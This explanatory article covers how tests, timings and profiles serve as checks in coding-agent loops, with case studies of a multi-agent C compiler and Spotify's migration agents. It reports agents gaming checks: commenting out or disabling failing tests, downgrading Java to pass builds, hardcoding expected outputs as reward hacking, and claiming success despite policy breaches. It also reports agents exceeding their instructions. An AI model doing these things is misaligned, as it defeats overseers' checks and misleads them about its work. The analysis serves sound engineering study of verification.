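# Verifier-driven coding agents: why tests, timings and profiles decide whether an agent can improve code

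## What an agent loop is and what its checks tell it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps to carry out a programming request. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, add features, translate programs between languages and speed up slow code. The model only takes in and produces text, so software called the harness opens files, runs commands, passes the results back to the model and decides when the work stops. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used harnesses. In everyday speech, "agent" means the model and the harness together.

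Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, define the harness more broadly, including memory, limits on what the agent may touch, and validators that inspect its output. The design of the harness affects results. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared leaderboard entries on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The entries all used Claude Opus 4.6 but had different harnesses, and their success rates ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%.

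The agent loop runs inside the harness and is the repeated cycle of proposing a change, checking it and using the result for the next change. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the request with instructions and a list of tools in a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies either with a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, or with a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of these rounds. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code typically handles a request to fix failing tests by running the tests, reading the errors, finding and reading the relevant source files, editing them and running the tests again.

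The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool, whether or not the code works. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code, warns that without a check to run, "looks done" is the only signal available. Claude Code users can add a script that runs whenever the model tries to finish and blocks it until the check passes, although the harness ends the loop anyway after eight blocks in a row. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a web page that must score at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, with a limit of five tries.

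### A small example

In an invented example with round numbers, a mailing program written in Python has a function that cleans up a list of e-mail addresses. It removes stray spaces, converts capitals to lowercase, and drops repeats, keeping the remaining addresses in the order they first appeared. To check for a repeat, the function scans every address it has kept so far. With 50,000 different addresses, this takes about 1.25 billion comparisons and 25 seconds. The project has one test for the function, which gives it eight addresses, three of them repeats, and checks that the expected five come out. A user asks an agent to make the function faster.

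The agent replaces the list of kept addresses with a set, which stores each item once and can look up any item almost instantly. The running time falls to 0.02 seconds, but the test fails because Python's sets don't preserve order. The test runner prints the five expected addresses beside the five actual ones, which are the same addresses in a different order.

So the agent goes back to the old code and tries something safer. It guesses that stripping spaces and capitals is the slow part, and rewrites that step. The test passes, but the function still takes 25 seconds.

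Now the agent runs a profiler, which measures how much of the running time each part of the program takes and reports the results as a profile. The line that scans the kept addresses accounts for more than 99.9% of the running time. The stripping takes about a hundredth of a second. The agent therefore keeps the ordered list for the output and adds a set for lookups. The test passes, and the run takes 0.02 seconds. The speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one, is 1,250.

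The agent had a test verdict, a running time and a profile to work from. The verdict shows whether the function gave the right output on the test's inputs. The test used only eight addresses, so an empty list might still crash the new version. Both the useless rewrite and the useful one passed, so the verdict could not distinguish them. Correct output can also fail to give users what they need. Michael Bolton, who writes about software testing on his site DevelopSense, imagines a calculator that correctly answers 2 + 2 with 4 but displays it in white on a white background, so the user cannot read it.

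Running times are easy to compare, but each applies only to the workload it was measured on, meaning the particular inputs and operations. If all 50,000 lines had held the same address, the old scan would have stopped at its first item every time, and the old and new versions would have taken about the same time. Timings also vary a little from run to run, so a drop from 25.0 to 24.8 seconds may not be a real improvement. Timing doesn't detect wrong code either. The shuffled version was wrong but ran as fast as the final one, and a function that returned an empty list would have been faster than both.

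A profile shows where a program spends its time, but not whether that work is necessary or what could replace it. The model had to come up with the idea of adding a set. A profile is also a poor way to rank versions, because some line always takes the largest share of the time, even after the last edit.

### Oracles and verifiers

An oracle is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is right. In the mailing test, it is the list of five addresses that somebody decided the function should produce. A verifier is a program that automatically applies an oracle to a candidate change and returns a result. Here it is the test runner, which calls the function and compares its output with the list. Gorinova and colleagues use "verifier" only for checks whose pass or fail is fit to block a change, such as tests, type checks and linters (programs that look for suspicious or untidy code). A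 running time can also be such a check once somebody sets a threshold. A reviewer's comments are feedback too, but they inform the next step without blocking the change.

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on the software tester Cem Kaner's site, describes two common forms of oracle: the expected result itself and a reference program that generates expected results. In the mailing example, the old function can serve as the reference program. It is slow, but its output on any list counts as correct for this request. A verifier could run the old and new versions on ten thousand random lists and compare the outputs, a method called differential testing, so nobody would have to write the expected results by hand. Other oracles have no verifier. For example, a customer may recognize a good report when she sees one, but a script can't make that judgment for her.

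The term "test oracle" comes from software testing, and Howden traces it to a chapter he published in 1978 (*Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles*, 2008). In a 1981 passage that Bolton reproduces on DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, hand-calculated values, or just an informal description of the requirements.

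In 1982 Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs for which nobody has such a mechanism, and called them non-testable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) quotes her description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A simulation of the airflow over a new wing is an example, because engineers who already knew the airflow would not need to run it. Howden reports that Weyuker suggested writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing the two. She also noted that testers can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. For example, they can reject a cosine of 4.2 because no angle has a cosine above 1.

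Researchers had worked on the problem extensively before language models could write useful code. Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 derived the oracle from a formal specification, and 245 derived it from another source, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on faults that are obvious in almost any program, especially crashes, and 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle. The survey still found that automatic judging of outputs lagged well behind automatic generation of inputs.

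When a coding agent's change should leave existing behaviour as it was, the old program can serve as the oracle for the new one. A request for more speed therefore usually comes with an oracle. A request for a new feature usually requires somebody to supply an oracle for the new part.

### Wrong verdicts and hidden tests

A verifier can pass a wrong change, which is a false acceptance, or fail a right one, which is a false rejection. Barr and colleagues formalise this by comparing the oracle a tester actually has, D, with the ground truth, G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every observed behaviour a), which rules out false acceptances. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)), which rules out false rejections. They add that, in general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete.

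The mailing test could easily have passed incorrect code. Python can order the strings in a set differently on each run, so with only two different addresses in the test, the version that shuffled them would have passed about half the time.

Some checks, by design, err in only one direction. Howden considers a program that merges two sorted files. A script can check that the output is as long as the two inputs combined. A wrong length proves a fault, but many faulty merges have the right length. A loop that treats this script as a full verifier will accept them, though it will never reject a correct merge.

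Which tests the agent can see also matters. It can read and run visible tests while it works, but not hidden tests, which are used for grading. SWE-bench, a benchmark that draws its tasks from issues in real software projects, keeps two sets of hidden tests for each task. Tests in the first set fail before the repair and must pass after it. Tests in the second set already pass and must keep passing, so they catch regressions, where a change breaks behaviour that used to work.

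Benchmark designers hide tests because an agent that sees them can write code to fit them. In the mailing example, an agent could have made the function return the five expected addresses without reading its input. This would be reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A hidden test with other addresses would expose it. Hidden tests also expose honest mistakes. A silent miss occurs when an agent submits a request as complete but the hidden tests fail.

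Hidden tests can also give wrong results. Those in SWE-bench come from the test files that developers changed in the original fix. Gorinova and colleagues object that these tests depend on the developers' choices, including which functions exist and what arguments they take. An agent that fixes the bug with a different interface can therefore fail the tests, which is a false rejection.

### Selection and guidance

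A check in the loop can help select which candidate to keep, guide the model's next attempt, or do both. The failed test in the mailing example did both, because it ruled out the shuffled version and its printed comparison showed that the order was wrong. The timing helped only with selection, ruling out the rewritten stripping step without indicating the real cause of the delay. The profile provided only guidance, by pointing to that cause.

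Selection alone can be effective when attempts take little compute. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. In twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and a reliable verifier will find the success without any error messages being sent to the model. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model sometimes succeeds. If its chance on each attempt is close to zero, twenty attempts hardly help, and the loop needs information that changes what the model tries.

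Search loops of this kind are older than language models. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program that generated every short sequence of machine instructions, at up to 50,000 a second, and tested whether each gave the same outputs as the original on a few chosen inputs. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (2009), by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, described a method that evolved variants of faulty C programs and scored them with tests that exercised the bug and tests that encoded required behaviour. Later researchers found that many of the accepted patches were wrong.

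Feedback that guides an agent's next attempt can be less accurate than the checks that decide which changes to keep. If a profile draws the agent's attention to the wrong line, the agent loses an attempt, and the next timing reveals the mistake. But a faulty change that passes the last verifier in the loop goes out with the finished code. The most trustworthy evidence tends to arrive too late to prevent this. Gorinova and colleagues sort feedback by speed. Tests and type checks are at the fast end, with results in seconds to minutes but a narrow scope. The most trustworthy evidence is at the slow end, and includes customer complaints, failures in production and changes that a team later has to undo. It takes days or weeks to arrive, after the agent's loop has ended.

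## Why a loop's results depend on its check

How much faulty code leaves a loop depends on how often the agent writes it and how often the last verifier accepts it. The verifier arguably matters more, because the agent can't reliably tell its right changes from its wrong ones on its own. The loop keeps whatever the verifier accepts, so any faulty change that passes ends up in the program.

Agents produce both correct and incorrect patches. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the benchmark's tests. Llama 4 Maverick submitted on 99% of runs and passed on 18%. Newer models do better but still make mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of requests that built on one another, and the agents completed between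 66% and 84% of them.

It is less clear that an agent can tell its good work from its bad. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a patch and a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance that the patch was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not run it. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%. The estimates were also little help in ranking patches, which would have let a user accept only the best ones despite the overconfidence. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, the reviewer rated the correct one higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs raised this rate to 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 but did not help GPT-5.2 Codex. The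 ten newer models that Cuadron and Gupta tested judged finished code correctly 53% of the time.

Researchers first reported that a loop's results depend on its check in work on mathematics and common-sense questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models review their own answers and try again. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The key kept the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, which it couldn't reliably avoid on its own. Part of that gain doesn't require better reasoning, because on a multiple-choice question even someone who guesses would do better with a key that keeps rejecting wrong answers.

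Later work has qualified the 2023 result. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them while still working on the answer. Models can therefore catch some of their own mistakes, but Kaddour and colleagues' figures suggest that this ability falls well short of what they would need to judge a finished patch.

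### The share of accepted changes that are right

Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, a the false acceptance rate (the chance that the check passes a wrong candidate) and b the false rejection rate (the chance that it fails a right one). A fraction p(1 − b) of all candidates are right and pass. A fraction (1 − p)a are wrong and pass. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore:

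p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose the check never fails a right candidate (b = 0) and passes one wrong candidate in twenty (a = 0.05). If the agent is right one time in five, 1,000 candidates include 200 right ones, which all pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. So 200 of the 240 accepted candidates are right, or about 83%.

On a harder task, where the agent is right one time in a hundred, the 1,000 candidates include 10 right ones and 990 wrong ones. About 50 of the wrong ones pass, so only about 17% of the accepted candidates are right. The check is as accurate as before, but there are far more wrong candidates for each right one.

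The table also includes an agent that is right nine times in ten, and shows the highest false acceptance rate at which 95% of accepted candidates are right.

| Chance that a candidate is right (p) | Share of accepted candidates that are right, if a = 0.05 | Highest a that keeps this share at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 0.0005 |

A good enough check could pass almost half of all wrong candidates in the easiest case, but only about one in 1,900 in the hardest. Knowing that tests catch 95% of bad changes is therefore of little use without also knowing how often the agent is right on that kind of task.

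False rejections do less damage. If the check fails half of the right candidates, the 83% drops to 71%, because the same 40 wrong ones still pass. If the check never passes a wrong candidate, false rejections don't affect the share, and the loop just needs more attempts.

### More attempts do not raise the share

An agent can make up for a low success rate by drawing candidates until the check accepts one, but only if the check is reliable. With an unreliable check the gains stall, because each candidate comes from the same mix of right and wrong ones and goes through the same check. A candidate accepted on the fiftieth draw is therefore no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

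The chance that the check accepts a candidate, right or wrong, is s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance that a loop with up to N attempts ends with a right candidate. It is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, the chance that the check accepts anything at all. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but do not change the first.

On the hard task, with p = 0.01 and a = 0.05, the loop returns a right result about 8% of the time after ten attempts and about 16% after fifty. More attempts can't raise this above 17%. After fifty attempts, the loop has accepted a wrong candidate 79% of the time and nothing 5% of the time. With a perfect check, it would accept a right candidate within fifty attempts about 39% of the time. It would never accept a wrong one, and it could keep trying in the remaining cases.

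Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) raised this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones by making more attempts. They sampled solutions to short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, used its few tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Several of these models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

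Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted solutions became less reliable as attempts went on. The loop finishes easy tasks early, so a task that has used up several attempts is probably hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time, and the tests pass a quarter of all wrong programs. A program accepted on the first attempt is then right about 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance equals the reward for a right one, the third attempt loses on average. When they set the penalty at four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

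Later work still finds that the check limits a loop's results, but shows that people can raise that limit by improving the check. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) studies checks in which a language model scores the candidates. It reports that finer scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria made these checks more accurate, which improved selection among candidates.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

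The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In Mehta's experiment, for almost every task either all five runs passed or none did. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all five failed. The wrong patches for the same task were also far more alike than patches for different tasks, which suggests that the model misread the issue the same way each time.

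When a model repeats its mistakes, extra attempts are less likely to find a right candidate than its average success rate implies. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Repetition also makes the check's mistakes repeat. A false acceptance rate of 5% is an average over many wrong programs, but a fixed test normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same program. If an agent writes the same wrong patch on twenty attempts and the test accepts the first, it will normally accept the other nineteen.

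Collecting more judgments doesn't necessarily make a check more reliable. Iyengar examined eight language models acting as judges of mathematics answers, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Majority voting did help on graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less. With timings, choosing the fastest of many candidates partly selects for lucky measurements.

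The formula also assumes a fixed false acceptance rate, which fits badly with how an agent loop works. The agent reads each failure and edits the code until the test passes, removing the mistakes that the test catches. Any mistakes left when the loop stops on a pass are ones that the test doesn't detect.

Suppose an agent writes 100 first drafts, again with p = 0.2 and a = 0.05. Twenty are right and pass, and four are wrong and pass. The agent then edits the other 76 until they pass too. If half of these end up right and the other half merely satisfy the test, the loop has accepted 100 changes, of which 58 are right. That is almost three times the 20 right changes accepted without feedback, but the share of accepted changes that are right has dropped from 83% to 58%, so a passing test is now weaker evidence that a change is right.

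This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to do tasks in a company's business software. The agent could respond to malformed requests and wrong field names because they raised errors, but poor business decisions and breaches of company policy usually raised none, and the agent almost always reported success. Tests that agents write for themselves also miss errors. On the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature.

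### Do stronger models need the check less?

If p rises to 0.9, 90% of changes are right without a check, so a check can add at most ten percentage points. Verification therefore seems to help mainly weak models, and there is some evidence for this. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 models as writers and checkers of answers to mathematics, knowledge and language problems, and found that checking helped weak to middling writers most. On one group of mathematics problems, a check by GPT-4o cut the gap between a small Gemma model and one three times its size from 10.3 points to 2.5.

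But in the same experiments, a stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound.

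The checkers in that study were language models, but Iyengar found the same pattern with ordinary tests on code. Across 17 models, the chance that HumanEval's original tests passed a wrong program rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both models are old now, and the trend matters more than either number. At p = 0.9, 0.6% of accepted changes are wrong if the false acceptance rate is 0.05, and 3.3% are wrong if it is 0.31.

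Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that were accepted, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. A weak model can do badly on the first measure and well on the second because it writes so many wrong programs that even a small fraction of them can make up much of what is accepted.

If a check gives a score, its users can compensate for a stronger writer by raising the pass mark. With 16 of the 19 scoring models Iyengar compared, the stronger of two writers got more wrong answers past a fixed pass mark. After he reset the mark for each writer, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A pass-or-fail test suite has no mark to raise, so its users have to write more tests instead.

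People also tend to give stronger models harder work, which lowers p again, and small error rates add up when changes build on one another. Cuadron and Gupta's agents finished only 51% of their twenty-request series on average. A stronger model needs the check less on a task of fixed difficulty, but this matters less in practice because the tasks get harder and the same tests catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

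### A perfect check with nothing to accept

The objection I find harder to dismiss comes from the other end.

If the false acceptance rate is zero, every accepted candidate is correct, however rarely the agent succeeds. But if the agent never proposes a correct candidate, a perfect check rejects everything, so the loop produces nothing. Iyengar looked at 175 systems that had attempted the same 500 SWE-bench issues and found 26 such tasks, which none of the systems had solved.

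An early study of self-repair shows the same limit in a milder form. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, run the tests, explain the failure and try to fix it. The tests that guided the repairs also decided the final grade, so a program could not pass the tests and then be graded as wrong. They compared repair with using the same number of attempts to write new programs. On a set of programming puzzles, GPT-4 did about 5% better with repair when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, but about 3% worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each.

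GPT-4's explanations of the failures held the repairs back. When human programmers explained the bugs instead, the fraction of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%, with the same tests and the same model writing the code. Agents in 2026 still face this problem. Cuadron and Gupta accurately told their agents whenever verification had failed, but more than half of the mistakes remained after one round of repair. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare failure message for three rounds.

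This objection rules out the strong form of the claim, that a better check by itself produces better code. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly argues from theory that how far a method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the verifier's error rates and how well the generator covers the good answers.

For a given agent and kind of task, false acceptances limit the share of accepted changes that are right, and more attempts can't raise that limit. Raising it takes a check that passes fewer wrong changes or an agent that proposes more right ones. The check matters most when the agent is rarely, but sometimes, right and when nobody reviews the code after the loop accepts it. Teams can estimate this limit for their own agent and tasks by grading a small sample of the agent's attempts by hand or with stronger tests. Iyengar's method does this with 8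 to 64 attempts per task, and he advises measuring again whenever the model changes, because the old false acceptance rate may no longer apply.

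## Test results as feedback

Most agent loops rely on tests as their main check. SWE-bench grades a patch with tests that must change from failing to passing and tests that must keep passing. An agent working on a fresh bug report usually has only the second kind, because nobody has written a test for the bug yet. So the agent often starts by writing a short test that reproduces the failure. It runs this test to confirm it fails, edits the code until the test passes, and then runs the project's existing tests to look for regressions.

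Bug-reproducing tests and regression tests can't replace each other. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 earlier works on using tests to judge patches. In one experiment it describes, researchers gave the repair loop access to the benchmark's own bug-reproducing tests, and some patches passed those tests but failed the hidden regression tests. A bug-reproducing test may also cover only the one example in the bug report, so a patch can fix that example without fixing the general fault.

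In another experiment from the same study, a loop revised patches for 449 bug reports, using tests that a model had written. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests rose from 50 to 64. The net gain of 22 passing patches therefore consisted of eight correct patches and 14 incorrect ones.

### What the agent reads

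A test runner normally prints a report and returns an exit status, a number that is zero if everything passed. The harness passes both to the model. The exit status means little if the runner skipped half the tests or crashed before reaching them, so Wu and colleagues advise recording which tests ran and how each one ended. They also describe older repair experiments in which one of the programs under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the test setup relied partly on the patched interpreter to determine whether its own tests passed.

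The test report has to be short because it becomes part of the agent's prompt and usually stays there for later rounds. If the agent reads a 5,000-line build log in each of ten rounds, the logs add 50,000 lines to the prompt, of which perhaps a dozen identify a fault. Those lines matter most, because knowing which test failed can save the agent several rounds of guessing.

Test speed matters because the agent waits for the tests in every round. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which larger test suites stopped some incorrect repairs but could also reduce the number of correct ones found within a fixed time, because testing left less time to search.

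The output also has to be repeatable. An agent learns what an edit did by comparing the results from before and after the edit, and the comparison only works if nothing else has changed.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. It may depend on random values, timing, or files that another test left behind. Earlier research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026) found that 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky.

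Developers who know a project learn which failures to ignore. An agent that starts each session without that knowledge sees a failure right after its own edit and has good reason to suspect the edit. It may undo a correct change or try to fix code that was never broken. Small failure rates also add up across a suite. If 50 tests each fail by chance on 2% of runs, at least one of them fails on about 64% of runs, so an agent waiting for a clean pass gets one on only about 36% of runs.

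The usual remedy for intermittent test failures is to rerun a failed test and accept a pass. This works when the test is at fault, but a change can also introduce a fault that appears only sometimes. If the new code crashes on half of all runs, a loop that allows three tries will accept it 87.5% of the time. Running the tests several times on the unchanged code first is safer, because a failure there can't come from the agent's edit.

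Developers can also screen new tests by running them repeatedly. One team described in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) ran every model-written test five times before showing it to developers. Five runs will almost always expose a test that fails half the time, but will probably miss one that fails one time in ten. Screening may matter more as agents write more of the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found code that relied on unpredictable values in 5.2% of agents' tests and 3.1% of people's, although not every such test is flaky.

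### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project that relied mainly on tests to supervise coding agents. Carlini had 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6 and without internet access, write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The hardest program this one was meant to compile was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

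A short script started a new session whenever one ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by writing a text file that the others could see, and merged its finished work into the shared version. No person or supervising agent assigned tasks. Each agent usually took the next obvious problem, such as a failing test.

Carlini wrote that under these conditions the verifier must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. The agents worked to pass the tests, with nobody present to notice if the tests checked for the wrong thing. Any fault the tests missed also stayed in the code that the next session built on. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and watched for the agents'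 mistakes so he could add tests for them.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features while adding new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change, and tightened the rules so that changes could not break existing code. These checks block regressions that the tests cover, but they don't make the agent less likely to write them. Carlini still mentions frequent breakage when he explains why he couldn't improve the compiler much further. He doesn't report how many regressions occurred before and after he added the checks.

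He also rewrote the test output for agents to read. The test program printed a few lines at most and sent the details to a log file. Each error in the log had the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that an agent could find it with a simple text search. The program also computed summary statistics in advance so that the agents didn't have to recompute them.

Carlini found that the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if he let them, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample on every run, which meant a new failure pointed to a regression. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

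### GCC as an oracle

At first the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could take a different failing one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

The agents could not divide the Linux kernel this way because it is a single program made of thousands of files, and one badly compiled file can stop it from working. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one.

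Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. A compiler translates a program file by file, and a later step joins the pieces, so one kernel can contain files from two compilers. The new test worked like this:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the remaining files with the new compiler.
2. Join the pieces and check whether the kernel works.
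3. If it works, the problem is not in the new compiler's share of the files.
4. If it fails, recompile some of that share with GCC and check again. If the kernel now works, the fault is among the files that went back to GCC. If it still fails, at least one fault remains in the others.
5. Repeat until only a few suspect files are left, then fix the compiler's handling of them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helped. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler miscompiles 20 of them. If every agent builds the whole kernel with the new compiler, they all hit the same fault first. If an agent instead uses the new compiler for only 50 random files, one of those will be miscompiled on average. The agent can find a single miscompiled file in about six builds by halving the set of possible files each time. Another agent with a different 50 files will probably be looking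 for a different fault.

Compiling the other files with GCC split one huge task into many small ones, so each agent could test its own fix separately. Once an agent had fixed how the compiler handled its file, its mixed kernel worked, even though many other files would still have broken a full build.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Repeatedly halving the set of files can miss these pairs, because both halves pass once the two files are separated. Carlini used delta debugging to find them, which systematically searches for the smallest combination of files that still fails.

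### What stayed weak

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It compiled several large programs, including the PostgreSQL database, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it could not yet replace an ordinary compiler. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still buggy. Linux also needs some 16-bit code to start up on x86 processors. The compiler's version of that code was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32, so the build used GCC for that part.

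Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities, since he had tried hard to fix several of these problems. The startup code is evidence for his view, because the agents couldn't meet the size limit even though it was an exact check. Earlier models also did worse on the same project; Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

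Carlini assigned one agent to improve the inefficient output, but he doesn't describe any speed test that the agent had to pass. He also didn't compare the same model with and without better checks, so we can't tell from his account whether missing checks or the model's limits caused the remaining weaknesses.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the compiler's code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Several design choices looked to him like ways to pass the tests instead of general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite.

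### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify uses agents for more routine work, such as moving thousands of software components to a new version of Java. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), its teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes) by November 2025. The company estimated that these migrations took 60% to 90% less time than they would have if the code had been written by hand.

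In *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025), Spotify describes three ways an agent can fail. If it produces no pull request, somebody may have to make the change by hand, which is a minor annoyance. If it opens one that fails the automated tests, an engineer has to decide whether to fix the half-broken code. The worst case is a pull request that passes the tests but is wrong, because reviewers can easily miss the error among changes to thousands of components.

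The agent checks its work through a single "verify" tool and isn't told what the tool does. The tool chooses verifiers based on the files in the project. For example, if it finds a pom.xml file, it runs Maven, the build system that uses that file. Many of the verifiers return only the most relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything passed. The agent can call the tool at any time, and the harness runs all relevant verifiers again before opening a pull request. If one fails, the harness shows the user an error instead of opening the pull request.

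Builds and tests didn't catch everything. Agents sometimes refactored code or disabled flaky tests without being asked. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, adds that early agents commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java to make a build pass. Spotify therefore added a judge, a language model that compared the finished change with the original request. It ran after the other verifiers and rejected about a quarter of the agents' sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in half of those cases, so the judge ultimately blocked roughly one session in eight.

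Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, recalled in Anthropic's *Office Hours* (2026) that the judge had raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%. Spotify has since removed the judge. Gustavsson said models had become good enough to work without it, and the engineers at QCon said it was too rigid and blocked valid changes.

These explanations are compatible. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of wrong changes and 10% of correct ones. If 30% of all changes are correct, about one in twenty rejected changes is correct. If 90% are correct, more than half of the rejected changes are correct, even though the judge's error rates are the same. Spotify had not formally evaluated its judge as of December 2025, so the judge's real error rates are unknown.

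Spotify made the remaining checks more thorough by moving them to its continuous integration system, which can build on both Linux and macOS. The agent's own machines lacked some of the permissions and operating systems the tests needed. The harness now opens a pull request only after those builds pass. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of the same talk, says that raw Maven output had overwhelmed the agent and that Spotify now has another model summarise build failures. This avoids writing a parser for every build system, but a poor summary could leave out the line the agent needs.

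By March 2026, teams were merging 1,000 of the agents' pull requests every ten days. Some of those changes may still be wrong, but Gustavsson said that Spotify's quality measures had held steady. He gave much of the credit to tests that predate the agents. The company had strengthened its tests years earlier, when it began merging simpler automatic changes without team review.

### How often benchmark tests are wrong

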